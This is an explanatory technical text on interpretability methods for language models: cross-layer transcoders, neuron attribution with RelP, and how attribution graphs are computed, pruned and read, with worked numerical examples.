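Here $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains all the output vectors of feature $i$, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and $c$. Multiplying each activation by the length of $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ prevents the CLT from reducing the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging output vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so it rises from 0 to 0.995 as its argument goes from 0 to 3, but barely rises as the argument goes from 3 to 6. The penalty therefore discourages activating additional features much more than it discourages strengthening features that are already strongly active.

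Cross-layer features shorten the chains that a researcher has to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, whereas the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) put all the Copenhagen features in layer 1. A missing feature is also less likely to break a shorter chain. But the shorter chain may leave out something the model really does. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT's graph does not show this mutual reinforcement.

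### What a transcoder misses and what it costs

Ameisen and colleagues tested how much of the 18-layer model their features captured by replacing every MLP output with the CLT's estimate. The largest CLT, with 10 million features, gave the same top token as the original model on 50% of prompts. They sampled these prompts at random from those on which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This leaves out the easiest predictions, so the match rate on ordinary text may well be higher. The match rate rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders of the same size.

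Half the time, the features alone lead to a different token, partly because errors build up as each layer receives the imperfect output of the layers before it. When studying a single prompt, researchers add the missing part back as error terms, which restores the exact output but does not explain where the error terms come from. Even with the largest CLT, errors made up a fifth of the inputs to important nodes in one example graph.

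Error nodes can also hide the whole computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers could see that refusal features were active afterwards but could not trace what had activated them.

A CLT also takes more compute to train than per-layer transcoders, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so per-layer transcoders need 17 encoder matrices and 17 decoder matrices. A CLT with the same number of features per layer needs 17 encoders and 17 + 16 + … + 1 = 153 decoders, which is five times as many parameters in total. For a model with 32 MLP layers, the ratio is almost nine.

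Ameisen and colleagues say that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes significant resources up front, but they think it is worthwhile because one CLT can be used on any number of prompts. They add that the rest of their method can use per-layer transcoders, or even neurons, instead.

### Neurons before the down-projection

Neurons need no training and leave no reconstruction error, because they are already part of the model. Most modern language models use gated MLPs, in which the neuron activations $h$ and the layer's output $m$ are

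$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\, h.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)$ lies between 0 and 1. The last step, the down-projection, maps the long vector $h$ back to the size of the residual stream. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. An activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of that vector.

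Earlier studies that compared neurons with learned features often used the entries of $m$ as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues argue that this was the wrong choice. The nonlinearity acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to line up with single entries during training. Nothing acts on the entries of $m$ in this way. Each one mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons, and its value depends on the choice of axes.

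### Scoring neurons in one backward pass

With hundreds of thousands of neurons in a model, ablating them one at a time would take far too long. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, a method that scores them all together. It starts with an ordinary run of the model on the prompt. It then holds three things constant: the attention shares, the size used for normalisation, and the factor $\sigma(z)$ in each neuron. With these held constant, a single backward pass gives the derivative of the logit difference $D$ with respect to every neuron's activation $v$. The score is

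$$\text{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial D}{\partial v},$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $x'$ is a matched prompt that calls for the other answer. If there is no matched prompt, zero takes the place of $v(x')$.

In gated MLPs, RelP halves the derivative wherever a neuron's gate side and up side are multiplied. Without this half rule, the credit along a path would double every time the path went through an MLP. Suppose a neuron's gate side is 3, its up side is 2 and its frozen factor is 1, so its activation is 6. If each side got credit equal to its value times its unhalved derivative, both would get 3 × 2 = 6, and the total credit would be 12, twice the real activation.

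The usual alternative to RelP, Integrated Gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on the matched prompt to its value on the original, and averages the derivatives at each step. This took ten backward passes in Arora and colleagues' set-up, and they cite earlier work that found the results noisy in deep models. RelP is also an approximation, so they checked the neurons it selected by ablating them in the original model.

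### The test on subject–verb agreement

The circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier came from this method. The test uses incomplete sentences in four patterns. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model has to prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence has a partner in which the subject changes number ("The secretary near the cars"), and the measure is the logit difference between the two verb forms. For each pattern, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to rank the units and 40 others to test the circuit.

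When Integrated Gradients was used for scoring, circuits made from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made from MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than those made from SAE features. RelP closed this gap, selecting about 200 of the nearly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs for this comparison came from Llama Scope, a public set. In Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, neurons again came close to SAE features, and using a wider SAE made little difference.

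Agreement is simple grammar with two fixed alternatives, so more open tasks may need larger circuits. The circuit also needed many more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They list the number of neurons as a limitation, and on a question about state capitals they picked 23 of the 257 neurons by hand.

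They also did not compare neurons with CLTs on this test. Ameisen and colleagues had done so on other measures and found that both types of transcoder substantially outperformed neurons. However, they selected the most active neurons, which may include some that have nothing to do with the verb and leave out weakly active ones that matter. Arora and colleagues point out that the fairer test would have used the same tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features.

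### Can people read neurons?

A circuit of 200 neurons explains little if nobody can tell what the neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that people can usually tell. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, helped first describe the vision neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

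The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used older models and weaker tools.

Cammarata warns against taking the new percentages as precise, since they depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

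*Media Monitor* also reports the first reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published in November, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%.

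They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they tested. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these estimates for the ablated neuron's activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

The 95% is weaker evidence than it seems because random text is an easy alternative. The substitution test is more demanding because the description has to be good enough to replace the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have multiple unrelated functions, and their descriptions work best for strong activations.

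*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that even the neurons most closely tied to a concept also respond to other concepts. However, each concept tends to produce its own range of activation strengths, with little overlap.

When explaining an output token, what a neuron writes matters more than everything that can activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to examine what neurons write. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one clear function as a promoter of output tokens, but a list of the texts that activate it would look like a mixture of unrelated things, and an automated description of those texts doesn't mention "John".

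Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also found that what a neuron writes keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher should therefore expect a fact such as Michael Jordan's sport to come from a group of readable neurons rather than a single "basketball" neuron.

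The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) makes the most detailed objection so far, which concerns sparsity. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test had also left intact a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model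 needed 12% of its active neurons, whereas Goodfire had kept 7.8% of those in the other experts.

These numbers are consistent with the circuit of 200 neurons. OLMo 7B, which is close in size to Llama 3.1 8B, needed about 105,000 neurons per token to keep its whole prediction nearly intact. Arora and colleagues only had to preserve the difference between two verb forms, and they gave the remaining neurons average values instead of zeros. Explaining why "have" beat "has" therefore takes far fewer neurons than explaining everything the model computes on a token, and the number needed for the full explanation grows with the model's size.

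inneratom-ai did not test whether people can read the neurons, and plans a separate study of the 90% estimate. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but pointed out that part of the purpose of interpretability is to explain surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary text may fail there. Cammarata also leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter, and a list of individually readable neurons would not reveal that.

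### Training models with fewer connections

All these methods look for a small circuit inside a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. On simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss. One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It detects the type of the opening mark, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

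Such a circuit is small enough to check connection by connection. But training this way is very inefficient, and the resulting circuits belong to the new model. Researchers can use them as hints about what to look for in an existing model such as Llama, but not to show why that model produced a token.

### Which units to use

The choice of unit depends first on where the answer comes from. If the answer is already in the prompt, as "Mary" is, attention heads are the natural starting point, because the researcher mainly wants to know why the model copied that name. If the model has to supply the answer itself, the researcher needs to look inside the MLP layers.

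Neurons are now a sensible default for finding these circuits in open models with gated MLPs, especially when studying only a few prompts or a model without ready-made transcoders. RelP needs one backward pass for each quantity it explains, and researchers can directly ablate the neurons it identifies. Neurons also suit comparisons between stages of training, since researchers would have to refit or check learned features at each stage.

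Transcoders are worth using when a good set already exists for the exact model being studied, or when a team will trace enough prompts to justify training one. They are more useful than neurons when a neuron circuit is too large to read, and a CLT in particular can merge steps that repeat over many layers. Before relying on a transcoder, the researcher should check how much of the computation on the prompt being studied is left in error nodes. If most of it is, as with the scrambled malware request, neurons are the better choice.

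Explaining many of a model's answers requires more than one type of unit. A head may attend to the athlete's name and copy it to the last position, where neurons map it to a sport. A graph can include heads to explain how information moves between positions, and neurons or features to explain what is computed at each position.

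## Computing and pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes what a model computed on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active units and the likely outputs, and its edges give the direct contribution of each node to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues rewrite the model so that direct effects add up, measure those effects, and then prune the graph to the parts that matter most for the output. They adapted the method from work by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda on per-layer transcoders. Tracking the effects is most complicated when the units are transcoder features, because these leave part of the model's computation unexplained.

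### The local replacement model

Three kinds of step in a transformer are nonlinear: the softmax that sets the attention shares, the division in each normalisation, and the MLPs. In all of them, the effect of one unit depends on what the others are doing. The local replacement model removes this dependence for a single prompt. To build it, a researcher

1. runs the original model on the prompt and records the attention shares, the size that each normalisation divides by, and the input and output of every MLP;
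2. replaces each MLP with the transcoder's features;
3. subtracts the transcoder's estimate of each MLP output from the real output, and adds the difference back as a constant, the error term;
4. holds the attention shares and normalisation sizes at their recorded values.

On this prompt, the error terms guarantee that every activation and logit matches the original model exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are good. A transcoder that had learned nothing would match just as well, because the error terms would contain the whole of every MLP output.

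Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. If a researcher changes a word in the prompt, the recorded attention shares and error terms no longer apply, so the researcher has to build a new local replacement model.

### Four types of node

| Node | One for each | What it writes | What it reads |
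|---|---|---|---|
| Token | position in the prompt | the token's starting vector | nothing |
| Feature | active feature at a position | its activation times its decoder (output) vectors | the residual stream, through its encoder (input) vector |
| Error | layer and position | the part of the MLP output that the features missed | nothing |
| Logit | likely output token | nothing | the final residual vector, through the token's unembedding vector |

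A feature active at two positions appears as two nodes. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output ends if it reaches one.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the method to Qwen-3 models. It sets each logit node's input vector to the token's unembedding vector minus the average of all the unembedding vectors, so that a component that raises every logit equally gets no attribution.

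### Computing the edges

An edge is the effect that a source node $s$ has on a target node $t$ without going through any other feature. With per-layer transcoders, its weight is

$$w_{s \to t} = a_s\, d_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, e_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder vector and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{s \to t}$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry a vector from the source to the target. In each layer, the vector can stay at its position unchanged, or a head can move it to a later position, multiplying it by the attention share and by $W_O W_V$. $J_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all such routes, with the frozen normalisation included.

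For example, suppose a "Digital" feature has an activation of 4, and a head at the last position gives 0.5 of its attention to that word. After the head's output-value step, the "Digital" feature's decoder vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the encoder vector of a feature that promotes a D. This route contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If a route through another head contributes 0.3, the edge weight is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5.

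A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, so its edge adds up what it wrote to each layer before the target:

$$w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{s,\ell \to t}\, e_t.$$

Edges for token and error nodes have the same form, with the node's own vector in place of $a_s d_s$.

The edges into a feature account for its whole input. With attention and normalisation frozen, the vector $x_t$ that the target reads is a sum of everything that earlier tokens, features and error terms wrote, each carried forward by its own $J$. Taking the dot product with the encoder vector gives

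$$h_t = e_t^{\top} x_t = \sum_s w_{s \to t},$$

where $h_t$ is the feature's input before its threshold. If the feature that promotes a D receives 1.5 from "Digital", 0.7 from a feature for acronyms and −0.2 from an error node, its input is 2.0. With a threshold of 1, JumpReLU leaves this unchanged, and the feature's activation is 2.0.

Some transcoders also add a constant bias to each feature's input. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to image-generating diffusion models, the edges into a feature therefore add up to its input minus the bias.

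The researcher can compute all the edges into one target with a single backward pass. They start the pass where the target reads the residual stream, use the target's encoder vector as the gradient, and block gradients from passing through MLP outputs, attention shares and normalisation sizes. The pass produces one vector at every earlier layer and position. The edge weight for a source is the dot product of that vector with what the source wrote there.

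The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues had on the order of a hundred active features per token position, and even short prompts could produce millions of edges. For longer prompts, they started from the logits and repeatedly traced back from whichever nodes currently had the most influence, counting untraced nodes as errors. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced at most 7,500 features per graph, which took seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

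### From edges to influence

A feature with no strong edge to the logit can still strongly affect it through other features. To measure this indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge weight and divide it by the total for its target, so that every target's inputs add up to 1. The table gives these shares for an invented graph based on the acronym prompt. "Say D…" promotes a D as the first letter, and "say …A" promotes an A as the second.

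| Target | "say DAG" | "say D…" | "say …A" | "Digital" | "Analytics" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DAG" logit | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "say DAG" | – | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "say D…" | 0 | – | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| "say …A" | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit passes through it, where each step chooses an input with probability equal to that input's share. The influence of "say DAG" is 0.5. The walk can reach "say D…" directly (0.2) or through "say DAG" (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so the influence of "say D…" is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.4 for "say …A".

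The word "Digital" has no direct edge to the logit, but the walk can reach it from "say DAG" (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10) or from "say D…" (0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32), so its total influence is 0.42. "Analytics" has an influence of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. The error nodes have a combined influence of 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.28.

In matrix form, let $A$ hold the shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (This $A$ is not the matrix of attention shares.) The entries of $A^2$ then give the strength of all two-step paths, those of $A^3$ the strength of all three-step paths, and so on. For "Digital", the three matrices contribute 0, 0.26 and 0.16, which again makes 0.42. The influence over paths of every length is

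$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The sum ends because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop. The closed form follows because multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ cancels every term except $I$. The logit's row of $B$ contains the influence of every node on that logit. If the graph has several logits, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighting each by its token's probability.

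Every walk ends at either a token or an error node. The share of walks that end at a token is the **replacement score**, here 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72. It measures how much of the output researchers can trace back to the prompt through features.

The **graph completeness score** gives partial credit to walks that reach an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the share of a node's inputs that does not come from error nodes, averaged over nodes with each node weighted by its influence. This is the share of the walk's steps that avoid an error node. In the invented graph, the average walk takes 2.3 steps, of which 0.28 land on an error node, so the score is 1 − 0.28/2.3 = 0.88.

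### Pruning

To make the graph readable, the researcher ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the fewest that together account for at least 80% of the total. In the invented graph, the total is 2.30 because each path counts toward the influence of every node on it. The top four nodes account for 75% of this total, and adding "Analytics" raises the share to 88%, so the researcher keeps the five named nodes and removes the error nodes.

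The researcher then prunes the edges, scoring each one by its share of the target node's inputs multiplied by the target's influence. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. The weakest edge, from "Digital" to "say DAG", makes up about 5% of the total, so they keep every edge among the five nodes and the logit.

Ameisen and colleagues picked these thresholds by hand. Pruning with them typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

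They show the trade-off on another fictional acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned nodes count as errors in these scores, because otherwise a researcher could raise the score by deleting the error nodes. Shrinking the graph from 236 nodes to 55 raises the share of important inputs it leaves unexplained from 13% to 30%. It makes sense to read the smaller graph first and return to the larger one if a step seems to be missing.

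A transcoder with few active features also gives a small graph, even before pruning. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a set of replications by five organisations introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath (2025), compared this approach with pruning. The best results came from using both, by training a transcoder with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have and then pruning the excess. Unlike a transcoder's sparsity penalty, pruning can take the particular prompt and output into account.

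### Suppressors and rival answers

Because the method takes absolute values, a feature can have high influence on a token by either promoting or suppressing it. Suppose the "DAG" logit receives +5 from "say DAG", +2 from each of the two letter features, and −8 from a feature that promotes closing the bracket. The bracket feature gets 8/17 of the influence, or 47%, and ranks first, although "DAG" would have had a higher logit without it.

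Setting negative weights to zero would remove the bracket feature from the graph. It would also remove any feature that promotes "DAG" by inhibiting the bracket feature, because that feature's path to the logit consists of two negative edges. It is usually safer to rank nodes by absolute values and then check the sign of each edge along the important paths.

The shares also hide cancellation between positive and negative inputs. A feature with inputs of +10 and −9 has a net input of 1, and the two sources get 53% and 47% of the influence. Removing the source of the −9 would raise the feature's input to 10, while removing the source of the +10 would lower it to −9 and switch the feature off. Influence is therefore useful for choosing which nodes to examine, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing them.

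A graph that starts from several likely outputs has the same drawback as the sums of logits described earlier, because it favours features that promote all of those outputs. Suppose a model gives "basketball" a probability of 0.6 and "football" 0.4. A "say a sport" feature adds 3 to both logits, while a basketball feature adds 2 to the "basketball" logit and subtracts 1 from the "football" logit. Weighted by probability, the absolute contributions are 3 for the "say a sport" feature and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 for the basketball feature.

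If the researcher starts from the difference between the two logits instead, "say a sport" contributes 0 and the basketball feature contributes 3. Changing the target this way requires only one new backward pass if the researcher has already run one for each feature involved, because the edges between features do not depend on the output. But their influence does change, so the researcher has to rank and prune again.

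### What the scores measure

The two scores can differ widely for the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs of the 18-layer model completing "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", one from a cross-layer transcoder and one from per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features. Graph completeness was 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

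Path length probably explains much of the gap. If each step has about a one-in-five chance of landing on an error node, a longer path is less likely to get back to the prompt. On the prompt about Copenhagen, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* also reports replications in which CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with equal parameter counts. Lindsey and colleagues add that the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

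More recent CLTs have reached similar replacement scores on a larger model. Zhuo and colleagues averaged the scores over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, leaving out prompts whose next token was easy to predict. Their method activates exactly 360 features per token, and the division among layers is learned during training. It had a replacement score of 0.617 and a graph completeness of 0.902. A CLT with JumpReLU, the activation function that Ameisen and colleagues used, scored 0.589 and 0.897.

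The JumpReLU version ranked second of four on both scores even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs least accurately. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its replacement score to its larger number of active features, 452 per token on average, which gave the graph more paths that avoid error nodes. Scores are therefore comparable only when the number of active features is similar.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph using all of a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because it has no reconstruction error. A perfect score doesn't make the graph easy to read. The same study compared transcoders with MLPs that keep only some of their neurons, in the practical range of 10 to 100 active units. The Gemma Scope transcoders, a public set from Google DeepMind, had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but another type of transcoder did not.

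A replacement score also does not test whether the features reproduce the model's output. One of the replication teams trained its GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the output closer to the original model's when transcoders replace all the MLPs at once. The gap between the two output distributions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

The names of the scores can also cause confusion. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions from the Neuronpedia website that credit only features the user has grouped. A user who has grouped only a few features will see low scores even if the full graph has few errors. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not score their hand-drawn diagrams, because these omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a maths problem.

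### When error nodes hide the story

An average score does not show where the errors are. In the scrambled malware request described earlier, they were on exactly the words the model must have used to recognise the request as harmful, so the refusal could not be traced back past those words.

Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising because the spelling was unlike the text the transcoder was trained on. It is still an awkward weakness, since unusual prompts are often the ones people most want to explain. Lindsey and colleagues report that many of the graphs from the replications had too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

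A researcher should therefore check the positions of the most influential error nodes before interpreting a graph. Errors spread thinly over the sentence frame may do little harm. But if most of the input at the athlete's name comes from errors, the graph can't explain how the model recognised the athlete, whatever its overall score.

### Software

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes a graph from a model, a matching set of transcoders and a single prompt, so researchers no longer have to write this algorithm themselves. It also prunes the graph, provides an interface for labelling and grouping nodes, and can change features in the original model to test the result.

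By default, the library starts from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. A logit difference, which the library also supports, is better suited to explaining why the model produced one answer rather than another.

The main constraint is the supply of transcoders. In November 2025, the library had per-layer sets for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and cross-layer sets for only two small models. The transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, so the library keeps their decoder vectors on disk until it needs them. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models.

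Neuronpedia runs the same software in a web browser for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B and requires no programming. The research group EleutherAI has a separate library called Attribute. CLT-Forge (2026) trains CLTs and computes graphs from them. Zhuo and colleagues have released their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base.

*ADAG* (2026) starts from the sum of the top few logits and scores neurons with RelP, the backward-pass method described in the previous section. It then groups the neurons and automatically generates a description of each group.

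Long texts remain difficult because the number of active features grows with every token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) addresses this by building graphs from features that each describe a whole turn of a conversation. On 300 conversations of two to six turns, features trained to describe whole turns had better completeness and replacement scores than per-token features pooled over each turn.

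### Learning which components matter

An attribution graph rests on a linear approximation, and nothing in its construction checks that the highest-ranked components can produce the answer by themselves. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking for exactly this purpose. Their method uses pairs of prompts that call for different answers, and gives every component $i$ a score $S_i$, initially zero. Each training step begins by drawing a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep, and turning the scores into weights between 0 and 1:

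$$\alpha_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The model then runs on the original prompt with each component $i$ set to $\alpha_i$ times its normal value plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value on the paired prompt. If the output moves towards the paired prompt's answer, gradient descent adjusts the scores to prevent it.

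With scores of 3, 0 and −3, for example, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and a budget of 2 gives 0.99, 0.82 and 0.19. Every weight rises with the budget and their order stays the same, so the circuit for a small budget is always contained in the circuit for a larger one. Earlier methods that learned such weights needed a separate training run for each circuit size. In these experiments, running them at many sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

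The method is closely related to Integrated Gradients, the averaging method that Arora, Wu and colleagues compared with RelP. After one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores equal those of a version of Integrated Gradients, and further training can correct them. Rankings from the weaker gradient methods tended to match the trained ranking for attention heads but not for MLP layers, which suggests that linear approximations go wrong most often in MLP layers.

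At the time of the paper, Matryoshka Attribution was first on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under a curve of circuit faithfulness against circuit size. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits often promoted the right answer far more strongly than the full model did, presumably because they left out components that suppress it. Such a circuit is good at producing the token, but it overstates how strongly the full model promotes it.

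Because this score has no upper limit and large circuits dominate it, Arora, Acharya and colleagues added a measure of how often circuits of various sizes still prefer the right answer, giving small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method scored higher than Integrated Gradients or slightly lower, depending on the units. Sampling small budgets more often during training made it score higher than Integrated Gradients, but somewhat worsened the benchmark score.

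This kind of ranking applies to a set of prompt pairs, and the finer-grained experiments took 5,000 training steps each. It can identify neurons that matter for addition in general, but it doesn't show the steps from "Digital" to "DAG" on one prompt. A researcher with a graph for a single prompt could use such a ranking to check whether the same components matter across similar prompts.

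## Reading the graph as a chain of steps

A pruned graph with hundreds of nodes is still too much to take in at once. To turn it into a claim such as "features for 'Digital' activate features for the letter D, which promote 'DAG'", a researcher has to work out what individual features do, decide which of them do the same job, and leave out most of the rest. Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer for this work, which goes roughly as follows:

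1. Start at the target logit and list the features with the strongest edges to it, negative as well as positive.
2. Label each of these features.
3. Follow the strongest edges into each one, label the features they come from, and repeat until the path reaches a prompt token or an error node.
4. Group the features that play the same role into supernodes.
5. Calculate the edges between supernodes and describe the strongest paths in words.

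### Labelling a feature

A researcher labels a feature from the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and the features it connects to. Features in early layers mostly respond to particular words, so the texts are usually enough to label them. Features in middle layers are more abstract and may need all three kinds of evidence. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable. They found a lot of structure in their graphs even with imperfect labels.

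A reader who relies on the texts alone can get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, examines the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". One late feature is active where "Austin" is the likely next token, so it looks like a "say Austin" feature, but it lowers the logit of "Austin". The researchers often saw late features of this type and suspect, without being sure, that these features regulate the model's confidence.

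A researcher can check the labels of addition features unusually thoroughly by recording each feature's activity on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. This let Ameisen and colleagues correct the label "sums ending in 5" for the feature that detects a 6 and a 9 as final digits. A feature for sums ending in 5 should also be active on 17 + 28, but this one looks up the answer only for 6 and 9 and passes it on to features for sums ending in 5. With the wrong label, the last digit of the answer would seem to appear one step too early in the chain.

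They also had trouble telling apart features for approximate sums at different scales. Most subjects can't be checked this completely, and they expect labelling to be much harder for something like the many gradations of refusal.

### The acronym graph

On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the researcher starts at the "DAG" logit and first comes to the "say DAG" features, which raise it. These receive input from features that promote a particular letter in a particular place. One step further back are features for the words that supply the letters. The graph has three main paths:

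- "Digital" → D in first place → "say DAG" → "DAG" logit
- "Analytics" → A in second place → "say DAG" → "DAG" logit
- "Group" → G in third place → "say DAG" → "DAG" logit

Another group, "say DA…", combines the first two letters, and inhibiting the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakens it. The "Analytics" features influence the logit mostly through this group, the A features and "say DAG". All of these are in layer 13 or later of the 18-layer model.

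In the first step of each path, attention carries information from the word to the last position, where MLP features amplify the part that favours the right letter. The word and letter features also have direct edges to the logit. The direct edges from the word features pass through attention heads but skip all later MLP features.

These paths explain the letters, but not why the model is writing an acronym or continuing from the N. The graph accounts for this with features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one, both of which have positive edges to the logit.

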